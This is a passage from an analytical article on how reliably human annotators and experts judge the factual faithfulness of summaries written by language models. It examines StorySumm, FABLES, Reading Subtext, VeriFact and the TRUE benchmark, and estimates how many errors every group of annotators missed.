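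However, shortening the source can make a faithful sentence look like an error, because a correct detail from another chapter of the novel has no support in the section. GPT-4o classed 95% of the errors it found as information from outside the text, and some of these may have been true to the book. The graduate students' labels presumably have the same limitation. This could partly explain why GPT-4o matched those labels only 52.9% of the time when it checked summaries against the full novel. Deng and colleagues attribute that result to the difficulty of long texts.

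### Rare errors in long conversations

Zhou and colleagues kept the whole source. Their 1,800 conversations range from 128 to 32,000 tokens, averaging about 10,300 for meetings and 12,900 for screenplays. To test automatic checkers, they had three graduate students verify the facts in 120 summaries and used the majority labels on 2,625 facts as the reference. Against these labels, the best of seven language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.871, and GPT-4o had 0.774.

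By Zhou and colleagues' automatic count, between 91% and 96% of the facts in each summariser's output were faithful. If about 5% of the 2,625 facts were unfaithful, there would be roughly 130 errors. Balanced accuracy gives those 130 facts the same total weight as the other 2,500, so a few labelling mistakes can noticeably change a checker's score. Suppose the students missed the evidence for 20 faithful facts, which is easy to do in a long meeting, and marked them as unsupported. A perfect checker would pass those 20 facts and so catch only 130 of the 150 labelled errors. Its balanced accuracy would be 93% instead of 100%, although the students had mislabelled fewer than 1% of the facts.

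## StorySumm: errors missed by annotators who agree

Annotators of long documents can miss an error because they never find the passage that contradicts it. This is much less likely in *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), which used stories that take only a few minutes to read. Its freelancers agreed with one another unusually well, yet other readers of the same summaries found many errors that the freelancers had missed.

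The StorySumm dataset has 32 stories, averaging 767 words, that amateur writers posted on two Reddit forums. Three language models each summarised every story in about a paragraph, making 96 summaries. Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2 summarised 11 of the stories, and the newer GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 summarised the other 21. The stories were obscure, so the models had probably not seen summaries of them in training.

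Annotators had to decide whether a summary misrepresented the story or included details the story did not support. The instructions told them to ignore commentary, such as a closing sentence about the value of friendship.

### The recruitment test

To choose annotators, Subbiah and colleagues had four MTurk workers and four Upwork freelancers label whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful. A summary passed if at least three of the four in a group called it faithful. The MTurk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the freelancers 64%. Subbiah and colleagues passed 45% when they did the same task themselves.

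The last two percentages match figures elsewhere in the paper for the 33 summaries by the older models, so the test probably covered only those. If so, the MTurk workers as a group flagged one of the 33. Subbiah and colleagues eventually concluded that 25 of them contained errors.

A summary with a single flag still passed, so the group's verdicts leave out some of what individual workers flagged. If each MTurk worker had flagged 8% of summaries at random, the group would typically have flagged about one summary. Even so, the workers clearly noticed very little.

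Subbiah and colleagues advise against using MTurk at all for judging faithfulness. Four workers are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the paper describes no training or screening for them. FRANK's trained MTurk workers did far better on news. StorySumm's result is a good reason not to rely on untrained workers on any platform.

### Three ways of labelling the same summaries

Subbiah and colleagues then labelled all 96 summaries in three ways. For the first, they hired three Upwork freelancers who were fluent in English and had labelled every sentence of a short practice summary correctly. The freelancers marked each sentence as consistent, inconsistent or commentary, and explained every inconsistency. Each earned $100, or about a dollar per summary. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two freelancers marked the same sentence as inconsistent.

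Thirty-five summaries were unfaithful by this rule, and the freelancers' Fleiss' kappa on sentences was 0.85. Most researchers would accept labels with agreement this high as the reference without further checks.

But the 0.85 probably overstates how well the freelancers agreed about errors. In 21 of the 35 unfaithful summaries, one of the three did not flag the unfaithful sentence. The 96 summaries contain 568 sentences, according to a follow-up study, *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025). If each unfaithful summary had one sentence that at least two freelancers flagged, and nobody ever flagged a sentence alone, kappa for flagging would be about 0.74. Any sentence that only one freelancer flagged would lower it further. The published figure presumably includes agreement on which sentences were commentary, which is easier to judge.

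For the second set of labels, three of the authors judged each summary as a whole. They considered themselves experts because they had experience of faithfulness research and a motive to be careful. All three initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Before looking at anyone else's labels, they discussed the rest until they agreed on every summary. They labeled 43 summaries unfaithful.

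For the third set, GPT-4 proposed several possible errors in each summary. Three freelancers wrote a short response to each proposal, saying why they agreed or disagreed, and then labelled the whole summary. They flagged 65 of the 96 summaries.

### Merging the labels

The authors and the freelancers who worked sentence by sentence flagged the same 24 summaries. The freelancers alone flagged another 11, and the authors alone flagged another 19. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.36. So high agreement among the freelancers did not mean that a second group of readers would produce the same labels.

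Subbiah and colleagues built a new reference from all three sets. They counted a summary as unfaithful if either the freelancers or the authors had flagged it, which gave 54. They also reviewed the flags from the group that saw GPT-4's suggestions, removing mistakes by hand. That group had flagged 21 summaries that nobody else had. The authors accepted six and rejected 15, bringing the total to 60 unfaithful summaries.

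The share of the same 96 summaries judged faithful therefore fell from 63.5% (61) to 37.5% (36). A researcher who had stopped after the first set of labels would have reported that the models' summaries were faithful nearly two thirds of the time.

The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many of the 60 each group found.

| | Fleiss' kappa | Summaries flagged | Unfaithful summaries found | Recall | False alarms |
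|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 35 | 58% | 0 |
| Authors | 0.27 | 43 | 43 | 72% | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 65 | 50 | 83% | 15 |

Recall rises down the table as kappa falls, so choosing the group with the highest kappa would have meant choosing the one that found the fewest errors. The kappas are not strictly comparable, though, because the freelancers in the first row judged sentences, while the other groups judged whole summaries, which usually lowers agreement.

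A flag from either the freelancers or the authors was enough to make a summary unfaithful in the merged reference, so only the assisted group could raise false alarms. The other two groups' zeros for false alarms therefore don't measure how careful they were. The merging also distorts the balanced accuracy that Subbiah and colleagues report, which is 79% for the freelancers, 86% for the authors and 71% for the assisted group.

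Some of the flags that nobody could overrule may be mistakes. If the freelancers and the authors each wrongly flagged 5% of the faithful summaries, about four faithful summaries would be labeled unfaithful in the reference. Subbiah and colleagues say they are sure the authors' 19 additional flags are correct, because three people agreed on each. But these three had disagreed about more than half of the summaries before they discussed them.

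One result does support the merged labels. The four freelancers from the recruitment test, whose labels were not part of the merge, flagged 12 of the 33 older summaries, and all 12 are unfaithful in the merged reference. Flagging 12 of the 33 at random would produce this result less than 2% of the time.

The assisted group had higher recall partly because it flagged more summaries. Flagging 65 at random would catch about 41 of the 60, so finding 50 is less impressive than 83% sounds. The gap between the authors and the unassisted freelancers could be due to chance. If the two groups were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 11 would happen about one time in five. All three recall figures are also too high if there are errors that nobody found.

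### What careful readers missed

One of the stories that misled the freelancers begins like a romance. The narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, she accepts, and he spends the next day dreaming of her and cooking pasta. He says several times, "Her heart was mine." When she arrives, she is puzzled to see only one plate. He stabs her, cuts out her heart and eats it with the pasta, as he has done with a different woman every year.

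Claude 2's summary reports the murder, but it opens with a protagonist "who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day" and later says he prepares a romantic dinner for her. The freelancers judged the summary faithful. Subbiah and colleagues say the misreading of the narrator's dreams is obvious once someone points it out.

A reader could defend the opening, because the narrator does end by looking forward to "a new love". The dinner is harder to defend, because the single plate shows that the meal was never for her. ChatGPT's summary of the same story also says that he prepares a meal for her, and Subbiah and colleagues list this among the errors that apparently only they noticed. Anyone reading the story for the first time will imagine a dinner for two and may not correct that picture after the murder, in which case a summary that repeats it looks right.

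Many readers are likely to make this kind of mistake, because the story itself causes it. Hiring more freelancers would help only if some of them read the story differently. FRANK's workers seem to have had a similar tendency to miss pronouns with no referent.

Subbiah and colleagues call 20 of the 60 unfaithful summaries easy, because all three sets of labels flagged them, and the other 40 hard. In their view, the easy errors tend to concern the main events, while the hard ones are small details or slight changes of meaning. One of the hard summaries uses a mixture of pronouns for a male narrator. Another says that a man turned a woman down and called her a Karen, but his husband called her that. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions caught the second error.

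StorySumm also suggests that errors will get harder to detect as models improve. Before the labels were merged, an error counted as hard if one of the three freelancers had judged the sentence faithful. By that definition, 6 of the 15 unfaithful summaries by the older models were hard, compared with 15 of 20 by the newer ones. With the merged labels the difference is much smaller, 15 of 25 against 25 of 35. The prediction is plausible, but these numbers are weak support for it.

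### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two incomplete searches can be used to estimate roughly how much both have missed. The mathematician George Pólya applied this idea to misprints in the 1970s, in *Probabilities in Proofreading*. If one proofreader finds *a* misprints, another finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the total number of misprints is about *ab*/*c*. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) analyses the rule in this form. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch have marks.

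Subbiah and colleagues did not make such an estimate, but one can calculate it from their counts. The authors found 43 unfaithful summaries, and the unassisted freelancers had flagged 24 of these, or 56%. If the freelancers flagged 56% of all the unfaithful summaries, their 35 flags imply a total of

35 × 43 / 24 ≈ 63.

The two groups together found 54 of the estimated 63 unfaithful summaries, so about nine would remain. The assisted group found six more that the authors accepted, which would leave about three undetected among the 96. Chance alone could easily move the estimate of 63 by nine in either direction, but at least 60 summaries are unfaithful if the merged labels are right.

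The calculation assumes that the two groups' findings are independent, meaning that the freelancers were no more likely to flag an unfaithful summary if the authors had flagged it too. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists this among the method's strong assumptions, along with the assumption that every member of the population is equally likely to be captured.

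Both assumptions are doubtful for summaries. Suppose there are 80 unfaithful summaries, 40 with obvious errors and 40 with subtle ones, and two groups work separately. Each group has an 80% chance of catching each summary with obvious errors and a 20% chance of catching each one with subtle errors. On average, each group would find 40 summaries (32 + 8), and they would have about 27 in common (25.6 + 1.6). The formula then gives 40 × 40 / 27.2, or about 59, well short of 80.

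The groups in this example never influence each other. Their findings overlap because the same summaries are easy for both, and a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many are left to find. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a page from a project that proofreads books, gives the same warning about Pólya's formula. In the extreme case, no reader notices a summary's error, so the summary never enters the counts and the estimate stays the same however many such summaries there are.

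Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate cases of a disease from overlapping registers. Hospital doctors who record a case in one register often report it to the other as well, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because researchers can't tell from two alone whether they depend on each other.

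StorySumm has a third source of labels, the assisted group, which found 50 unfaithful summaries. The unassisted freelancers flagged 29 of these and the authors flagged 35. If those flags were independent, about 20 summaries would be flagged by both (29 × 35 / 50), and 20 were. So there is no sign among these 50 that the freelancers and the authors tend to miss the same summaries.

But this check depends on the 15 flags that the authors rejected. The authors had already passed those summaries, so they were judging whether they themselves had overlooked something. If all 15 flags had been right, the assisted group would have found 65 unfaithful summaries. Independence would then predict about 16 coinciding flags instead of the actual 20, and the known total would be 75, well above the estimate of 63. The authors were probably right about most of the 15, since at least some of GPT-4's suggestions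 were plainly wrong. Still, 63 is best read as a low estimate. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* reports that researchers cannot directly test the assumption behind it.

### When GPT-4 suggests an error

The prompts required GPT-4 to name a possible inconsistency, even if the summary had none. Every suggestion about a faithful summary was therefore wrong, and the freelancers had to notice this.

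The freelancers often accepted GPT-4's suggestions when they were wrong. One summary describes a character called Hope as a victim of a curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was an error because the curse was on Hope's father, and the freelancers agreed. The story does include the line "She cursed my father", but Hope suffers under the curse too, and elsewhere says that the same woman "cursed me to this life", so the summary was right.

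A false suggestion of this kind is persuasive because part of it is true. A freelancer who looks up the line about the father will find it and then have little reason to keep looking. But rejecting the suggestion requires finding a second passage, which GPT-4 did not mention.

In total, the assisted group wrongly flagged 15 of the 36 faithful summaries, or 42%. This did limited damage in StorySumm because most of the summaries had errors, but it would be a serious problem with a better summariser. If 50 of 1,000 summaries were unfaithful and the rates stayed the same, the group would catch about 42 of them and raise nearly 400 false alarms. Someone would then have to review over 400 summaries, rather than all 1,000, to find those 42.

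Subbiah and colleagues tried two other kinds of help on only the 33 older summaries. In one, Claude wrote a critique of each summary. In the other, GPT-4 named one possible error and argued both for and against it.

| Freelancers judging whole summaries | Unfaithful summaries found, of 25 | False alarms, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 12 | 0 |
| Claude's critique | 9 | 3 |
| One possible error, argued both ways | 16 | 3 |
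| Several possible errors | 21 | 1 |

The groups had between three and five members, and there are only eight faithful summaries, so small differences mean little. Still, freelancers with Claude's critique found no more than those without help. The critique that Subbiah and colleagues print suggests a reason. The summary claims that a character called Daniel agrees to go to rehab the first time he wakes up in hospital, and Claude correctly points out that he agrees the second time. It then calls this error minor and concludes that the summary is otherwise consistent. Freelancers who trusted that conclusion would mark the summary as faithful even though they had read about its error.

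GPT-4 listed possible errors without giving an overall verdict, which may be why its list helped more. The lack of a verdict may also explain why the assisted freelancers agreed so little (kappa 0.23), whereas seeing Claude's verdict raised agreement in *UniSumEval*. Each freelancer in StorySumm had several suggestions to accept or reject, and different freelancers could accept different ones.

A larger experiment shows how readily people adopt a model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in excerpts from conversations about health and local concerns. In the main part of the experiment, 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by all five workers on an excerpt when they saw no suggestions. When the interface highlighted those labels in advance, the figure rose to 38%. Workers who saw suggestions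 were more confident but no faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' majority labels to score GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking a story, and nobody established which labels were better, but a model can clearly score well on labels it helped to create. StorySumm's reference is partly protected from this because Subbiah and colleagues reviewed the flags that only the assisted group had raised. This protection matters because they later test automatic checkers, including GPT-4, against both the freelancers' labels and the merged ones.

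Annotators can also see the model's suggestions after giving their own labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study in which people labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, did this to avoid steering them. The original labels were usually correct but incomplete, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels and recall often around 0.5. For example, annotators overlooked an Italian speaker's remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which the model correctly took as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. In StorySumm, the freelancers saw GPT-4's suggestions before labelling the summary, so nobody can tell which errors they would have found or which faithful summaries they would have passed on their own.

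### Missed errors and differences of interpretation

Some of the errors flagged in the merged reference are debatable. In one story, a small terrier hears a girl say "I'll see you tomorrow" and concludes that his name is Tomorrow. A summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow", and the reference counts this as an error because the reader is supposed to realise that the dog has misunderstood. Someone who accepts the dog's point of view, as the narrator does, could reasonably disagree.

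In the 2025 follow-up, two authors went through all 568 sentences and marked those that reasonable readers could judge differently. Most of the unfaithful sentences were in this group. For example, one summary says that aliens abducted someone, while the story mentions only strange figures. Other sentences used words that only partly matched the story's, added a small detail that the story made likely, or left out an important cause.

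The overlap may be somewhat exaggerated. The two authors identified these kinds of ambiguity by reading the annotators' disagreements and explanations, and annotators had explained only the sentences they flagged, so the authors had more material for finding ambiguity in unfaithful sentences than in faithful ones. Subbiah and colleagues also found that readers disagreed about summaries written by people. Graduate students summarised 15 of the stories, and three freelancers gave the same label to 76% of the students' sentences and 73% of the sentences in the models' summaries of the same stories. The disagreement therefore can't be due only to the way language models write.

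How many unfaithful summaries the freelancers missed depends on where one draws this line. Before the merge, they had passed 25 summaries that the reference counts as unfaithful. If eight of those were fair interpretations, the freelancers' recall would rise from 58% to 67%. That would still leave 17 summaries with errors that three people, as a group, did not flag, although the stories were typically less than a page long. In some of these, one freelancer may have noticed the error but been outvoted, because the rule required two flags on the same sentence.

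The kind of text also limits how far the recall figures generalize. Amateur stories can be confusing by accident or by design, and twist endings encourage the misreading found in the valentine summaries. News articles rarely have such twists. However, Subbiah and colleagues removed any story too ambiguous for them to agree on, which should have made the rest easier to judge.

The 96 summaries also provide less evidence than summaries of 96 different stories would, because they come from only 32. In one story, a narrator visits the grave of a cruel mother and hears her insults, and all three models wrote that the visit was comforting or the memories fond. A reader who misunderstood that story could have mislabeled all three summaries.

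Finally, the authors were the experts, the judges of the other groups' flags, and the people who had argued that the standard labels were incomplete. They labelled the summaries before seeing anyone else's answers, which is a safeguard for their role as experts but not for the other two. The stories' writers took no part in deciding what the stories meant.

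## Judges who know the source: book readers, story authors and clinicians

The researchers who built StorySumm had practice in finding errors, but they were reading each story for the first time, like their freelancers. People can also be expert judges because they know the source or the field. The reporter who wrote the article about the Mill Street pool would remember that it mentions no protest, and a council lawyer would know whether the vote makes the closure final. A fact-checker might know neither of these things but, with practice in finding errors, would compare every date in the summary with the article.

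Knowing the source should help judges most when it is long, or when it misleads people on a first reading, as the valentine story did. Expertise in the field helps them work out what a source implies, but it can also make an unsupported statement look right if the statement describes what usually happens.

### Readers who had already finished the book

An annotator has to read a novel to judge a summary of it properly, which takes roughly six hours for a book of about 90,000 words. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided paying for this time by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. They recruited 14 native English speakers through Upwork and bought copies of 26 books these people had read, all but one of them fiction. Nearly all the books had come out in 2023 or 2024, so summaries of them were unlikely to be in the language models' training data.

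Five models summarised each book. GPT-4 then split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim made sense on its own. Kim and colleagues compared 100 of these claims with the summaries and found that GPT-4 had not added or changed anything. In a sample of 20 summaries, the claims did not cover about 4% of the sentences, most of which were generic remarks about intrigue and danger.

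One reader judged all five summaries of a book, about 120 claims in total. The work took 11 hours on average and paid $200. For each claim, the reader chose one of four labels, explained the choice and quoted passages from the book as evidence where possible. The interface showed the book's full text and included a keyword search.

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The claim accurately reflects the book | 2,422 | 77% |
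| Partial support | The book supports only part of the claim | 417 | 13% |
| Unfaithful | The claim misrepresents the book | 248 | 8% |
| Can't verify | The reader could not decide | 71 | 2% |

Readers chose "partial support" more often than "unfaithful", so the error rate rises from 8% to 21% if partly supported claims count as errors. Kim and colleagues left these claims out when they tested automatic checkers, because they considered the "partial support" label more subjective. Readers labelled 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other four models. All five models date from early 2024 or before.

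### Errors that no single passage contradicts

Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims, leaving out about 40 for which the reader's explanation was unclear. A single passage was enough to refute 36.8% of them, while another 50.2% needed indirect reasoning. In one example, the claim was that two characters called Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. The reader objected that they have none, because Jack grew up rich and Alex evidently does not live as Jack does. No sentence in the book denies that they have anything in common, so a keyword search would not have refuted the claim.

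The indirect group also includes claims that the reader rejected because nothing in the book supported them, such as the claim that Maggie, a retired spy, is a skilled assassin. Someone who knows the book can reject such a claim quickly, but anyone else would have to read the whole book to be sure that nothing in it supports the claim.

Readers rejected a further 7.2% of the unfaithful claims on subjective grounds. One claim described a character, Forest, as torn between protecting his sister and confronting his past actions. The reader wrote, "I don't think Forest makes any real effort to confront his past actions", but another reader could reasonably disagree. Judging the remaining 5.7% required information from outside the book. For example, a reader rejected the claim that *Wildfire* is the first book in its series because it is the second, which the book doesn't mention. The same reader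 might well have accepted "the second in its series", although the book doesn't support that claim either.

The quotations only partly allow other people to check the labels. Readers quoted something for 3,051 of the claims, but in the analysis of unfaithful claims, only a little over half of the explanations had a quotation for every part. Many quotations were too short to mean much to someone who had not read the book, since they referred to "him" or "her" where the claim used names. One reader was "able to tell right away whether the claim was true or false" but struggled to find a passage that proved it. Another pointed out that for themes and writing style, the only adequate quotation would be the whole book.

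### What one reader per book leaves unmeasured

Only two of the 26 books had a second reader. The two readers of each book agreed on 91.3% of the 115 claims they both labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. If every label other than "faithful" counts as a flag, these figures are consistent with each reader flagging about 15 claims, ten of them the same. By this rough reconstruction, the second reader flagged five claims that the first had labelled faithful. At the same rate, second readers for the other 24 books would have flagged about 125 more claims. Some of those flags would be mistakes or matters of taste, but there is no way to tell how many.

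Kim and colleagues also checked whether readers were consistent with themselves. For five books, they looked for claims in the first summary a reader judged that meant the same as claims in the last. They found 46 such pairs, and the reader gave both claims the same label every time. Someone labeling carelessly would not have been this consistent. But a claim that appears in two models' summaries is likely to concern a main event and to be correct, so the test probably included few difficult claims. It also can't detect misreadings, because a reader who has misunderstood a character will misjudge both versions of a claim in the same way.

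Having one reader per book is less of a problem for comparing models than for comparing books. A strict reader marks down all five summaries of a book, so strictness alone should not put one model ahead of another. But a book's low scores could mean either that it was hard to summarise or that its reader was strict.

Readers' memory is another source of uncertainty. Some may have finished a book months earlier, and they were told they should not need to reread it. A reader who remembers the plot well can still accept a wrong detail, such as where a conversation happens. Asking for quotations reduces this risk somewhat, because readers usually had to go back to the text even for claims they were sure about.

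### Writers judge summaries of their own stories

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine experienced writers, eight with a degree in writing, who contributed 25 unpublished short stories. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 each summarised every story, except that Claude refused two because of their content. The writers rated the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4 for faithfulness, coverage of the plot, coherence and analysis of the themes. Seven of the nine then marked individual errors.

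The writers gave 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's the top mark for faithfulness, which meant that everything in the summary was correct. Those models are long out of date, but their errors show what a writer's knowledge adds. In one story, a narrator on a summit says, "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator died there, but a summary said the narrator decided to stay. In another story, Claude misidentified the person the narrator was attracted to because it missed hints such as "He looked nice" and "I felt warm in the cheeks".

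The writers took 5 to 10 minutes to review the summaries of one story. The researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes because they had to read the story first.

Even though the writers knew the stories well, they rated some summaries fully correct and then found mistakes in them. Summaries with the top mark for faithfulness contained 0.89 marked faithfulness errors on average, about the same as summaries with the next mark down (0.87). The writers rated each summary before marking errors, so they may have noticed some errors only on the second, closer pass. Only about 20 summaries got the top mark, so a few bad ones could account for most of the errors. Still, the mismatch between ratings and marked errors is another reason to have annotators judge small pieces of a summary, as LONGEVAL's did.

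Each story had only one judge, so there is no agreement figure for the writers' judgments. Three language-processing researchers sorted 60 faithfulness errors by type with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51, which measures agreement on the categories, not on whether the errors were real. Subbiah and colleagues did not report how their own verdicts on the summaries compared with the writers'.

Subbiah and colleagues compared the writers with two language models that answered the same questions. GPT-4's faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the writers' scores, and Claude's had a correlation of 0.05. Claude gave 85% of the summaries the top mark, while the writers gave it to 27%. The researchers concluded that models could not replace skilled human judges for this task. That seems right for Claude, but GPT-4's result is harder to judge because nobody knows how well a second careful human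 reader would have matched the writers.

### Whether the author's intention should decide

*Reading Subtext* includes the writer's intention in its analysis scale, where the top mark is for a summary that touches on the interpretation "you hoped to communicate as the writer". The faithfulness question is only about the story, but writers can't easily forget what they had in mind when they wrote it.

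Letting authors make the final judgement would settle disputes like the one in StorySumm over whether a terrier is called Tomorrow. Authors can also point out clues that other people miss, and their own plot twists can't mislead them. However, the summariser and other readers have only the text. If a writer meant the narrator to die but left no sign of it in the text, a summary in which the narrator lives is faithful to the story as written.

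A text can also support readings its author did not intend. One writer praised a summary for "analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done".

It seems best to have the author explain what a passage means and where the clues are, then base the faithfulness label on whether other careful readers find those clues convincing. In the summit story, readers who had missed the narrator's death could return to the text and decide whether "The cold settled into me" and the lines around it really imply that the narrator died. This would take only two or three extra readers per story, and it would distinguish errors that other readers can verify in the text from those that only the author can see.

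### Clinicians who check patient records

Unlike story authors, doctors who check summaries of patient records for research usually know the field well but have never met the patient. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients whose anonymised records are available to researchers. Each patient had one summary by the hospital's own clinicians and one by a language model. Chung and colleagues divided every summary both into sentences and into single claims, which gave 13,290 statements.

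Three clinicians, from a group of 25 who all co-authored the study, judged each statement. They worked from a searchable file of the patient's notes and did not know whether a person or a program had written the statement. A statement was "supported" if the notes fully backed it, "not supported" if they contradicted it or backed only part of it, and "not addressed" if they did not mention it. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgment.

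The table shows how often two clinicians gave the same label.

| Statements | All statements | At least one clinician chose "not supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Program's summaries, single claims | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Program's summaries, sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Clinicians' summaries, single claims | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Clinicians' summaries, sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% |

The last column leaves out every statement that all three clinicians considered supported, so its figures should be lower. They would still be high if the clinicians usually recognised the same errors, but they are all close to 33%, the figure for a two-to-one split. Unanimous verdicts on the remaining statements must therefore have been rare.

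Chung and colleagues also report that all three clinicians chose different labels for 478 statements. Together with the last column, this implies that when at least one clinician chose "not supported", all three did so only about 4% to 8% of the time. Some of this disagreement was about whether a statement contained an error, and the rest was about the kind of error, since "not addressed" also means that a statement lacks support.

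Several features of the task made disagreement likely. A sentence can contain one claim that the notes support and another that they don't, but it gets only one label. This probably explains much of the higher agreement on single claims. Almost 20% of the sentences from the clinicians' own summaries were instructions, questions or fragments that couldn't be judged true or false. The two negative labels are also easy to confuse. For example, if the notes describe severe heart trouble but never mention cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, a "history of cardiomyopathy" could be labeled either partly supported or not addressed.

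Automatic sentence splitting also caused problems. A program combined a list of tests and a list of negative findings into the claim that an ultrasound of the patient's heart had shown no infection around the eyes. A doctor will know that a heart scan can't show the eyes, but the three labels don't provide a clear way to mark the claim as nonsense.

The majority vote decided every label except in the 478 cases where all three clinicians disagreed. Those went to two more physicians and, if they disagreed, to a discussion with a third. As a result, two clinicians who had overlooked a contradicting note outvoted one who had found it. Chung and colleagues accurately describe the resulting labels as the judgment of an average clinician, but reference labels should ideally meet a higher standard.

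They also suggest that their checking program is better than the average clinician, because it matched these labels for 92.7% of the sentences in program-written summaries, whereas clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. But the 88.5% is for single claims, and it compares one clinician with another instead of with the majority. Individual clinicians matched the majority for about 92% of those sentences and 94% of the claims, by a rough estimate from the pairwise figures, compared with 92.7% and 88.8% for the program. The estimates for clinicians are somewhat too high, since each clinician's own vote helped decide the majority.

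Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, avoided this problem by comparing each physician with the majority of the others. Seven hospital physicians checked 60 program-written discharge summaries for whether each contained three important facts chosen by senior doctors. For half of the summaries, the average kappa between one physician and the majority of the other six was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.83).

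These physicians were looking for a given fact in a short summary, much as the crowdworkers did for RoSE, and did not have to check whether the record supported it. Their agreement was still far from perfect, possibly because some of the "facts" combined several details. One was that the patient came in with a recurrent cancerous blockage of the bile duct and high bilirubin, and needed a drain. If a summary mentions the blockage and the drain but not the bilirubin, two physicians can read it correctly and still disagree about whether the fact is present.

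*CARE* (2026), another study of medical summaries, reports how well pairs of clinicians agreed on which sentences were hallucinated. Their F1 scores, which here are the same as agreement on the flags alone, ranged from 0.44 to 0.80. Each clinician flagged only 2 to 32 sentences per dataset, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that medical training does not ensure that two people flag the same errors. These results do not show how much medical training helps, because neither Chung and colleagues nor Grolleau and colleagues had laypeople judge the same items.

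### When the judge knows more than the source

Field knowledge can make a false statement more convincing. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, one AI-written summary referred to a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". Doctors often raise a dose for this reason, so someone relying on medical knowledge alone would have had no reason to object. A clinician who checked the full record found instead that the patient had tolerated the starting dose well and that the repeat blood test for diabetes control had not been done yet.

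The same knowledge can justify statements that a layperson would reject. Suppose a record lists metformin and a very high average blood sugar, and a summary describes "poorly controlled type 2 diabetes". Most doctors would accept this, although the diagnosis isn't in the notes. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that studies of medical summaries have often counted legitimate clinical inference as hallucination because their criteria were too literal. If the instructions don't specify how much inference to allow, two clinicians who both read the record correctly may still disagree, because one applies the literal standard and the other the clinical one.

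The clinicians who wrote the original hospital summaries knew more than the surviving records contain, because they had talked to the patients and seen notes from other wards that are missing from the research database. If they had judged the summaries, they might have accepted true statements that these records do not support, just as a story's author might accept an interpretation they had in mind but never wrote into the story. Such judges need to separate what they know from what the document shows, and asking them for quotations is one way to make them do so.

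Knowing the source helps judges most with claims that no single passage confirms or contradicts. Other judges would have to read the whole source, or might trust a first impression. Two people who know a book equally well can still disagree about how far an inference may go beyond the text, or whether a partly correct claim is an error. Agreement among such judges is also hard to measure, because few people have read the same new novel or treated the same patient, and an unpublished story usually has only one author.

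## Rechecked benchmarks: wrong labels and unclear cases

Benchmarks for automatic checkers usually give each summary a single label, consistent or inconsistent, so that label depends on the rule for combining several people's judgments.

*TRUE* combines 11 existing datasets, and its rule for labeling a summary consistent varies between them. It counts a SummEval summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency, so one dissenter is enough to fail it. For FRANK, it uses the majority verdict on each sentence, so a lone dissenter is outvoted. The table compares a strict rule with a majority rule on the same expert scores, counting any score below 5 as a vote against the summary.

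| Three experts' scores | All must give 5 | Two must give 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | Consistent | Consistent |
| 5, 5, 3 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| 5, 4, 4 | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

A summary could still have scores of 5, 5 and 3 after SummEval's second round. The 3 may come from the only expert who noticed an error or from one who was too strict, and neither the strict rule nor a majority rule distinguishes these cases. Under the strict rule, 81.6% of SummEval's 1,600 summaries are consistent. A majority rule would give the same share or a higher one.

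The rule for combining annotators' judgments can greatly change how many summaries count as faithful. Maynez and colleagues counted the BBC summaries they collected as unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked a word in common. By that test, between 21% and 27% of each writer's or program's summaries were faithful. *TRUE* takes a majority vote on whether a summary contains any hallucination, and only 10.2% of the summaries pass.

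*TRUE* scores checkers by ROC AUC, the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. The measure needs no pass/fail cut-off, so a checker doesn't lose points merely for being stricter or more lenient than the people who labelled a dataset. But it doesn't protect against wrong labels. A manual inspection for *TRUE* found wrong labels in 10 of 100 randomly chosen examples, and in 35 of 80 examples that the three best checkers had all apparently got wrong. The examples included dialogue and other kinds of text as well as summaries.

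### The recheck of DeFacto

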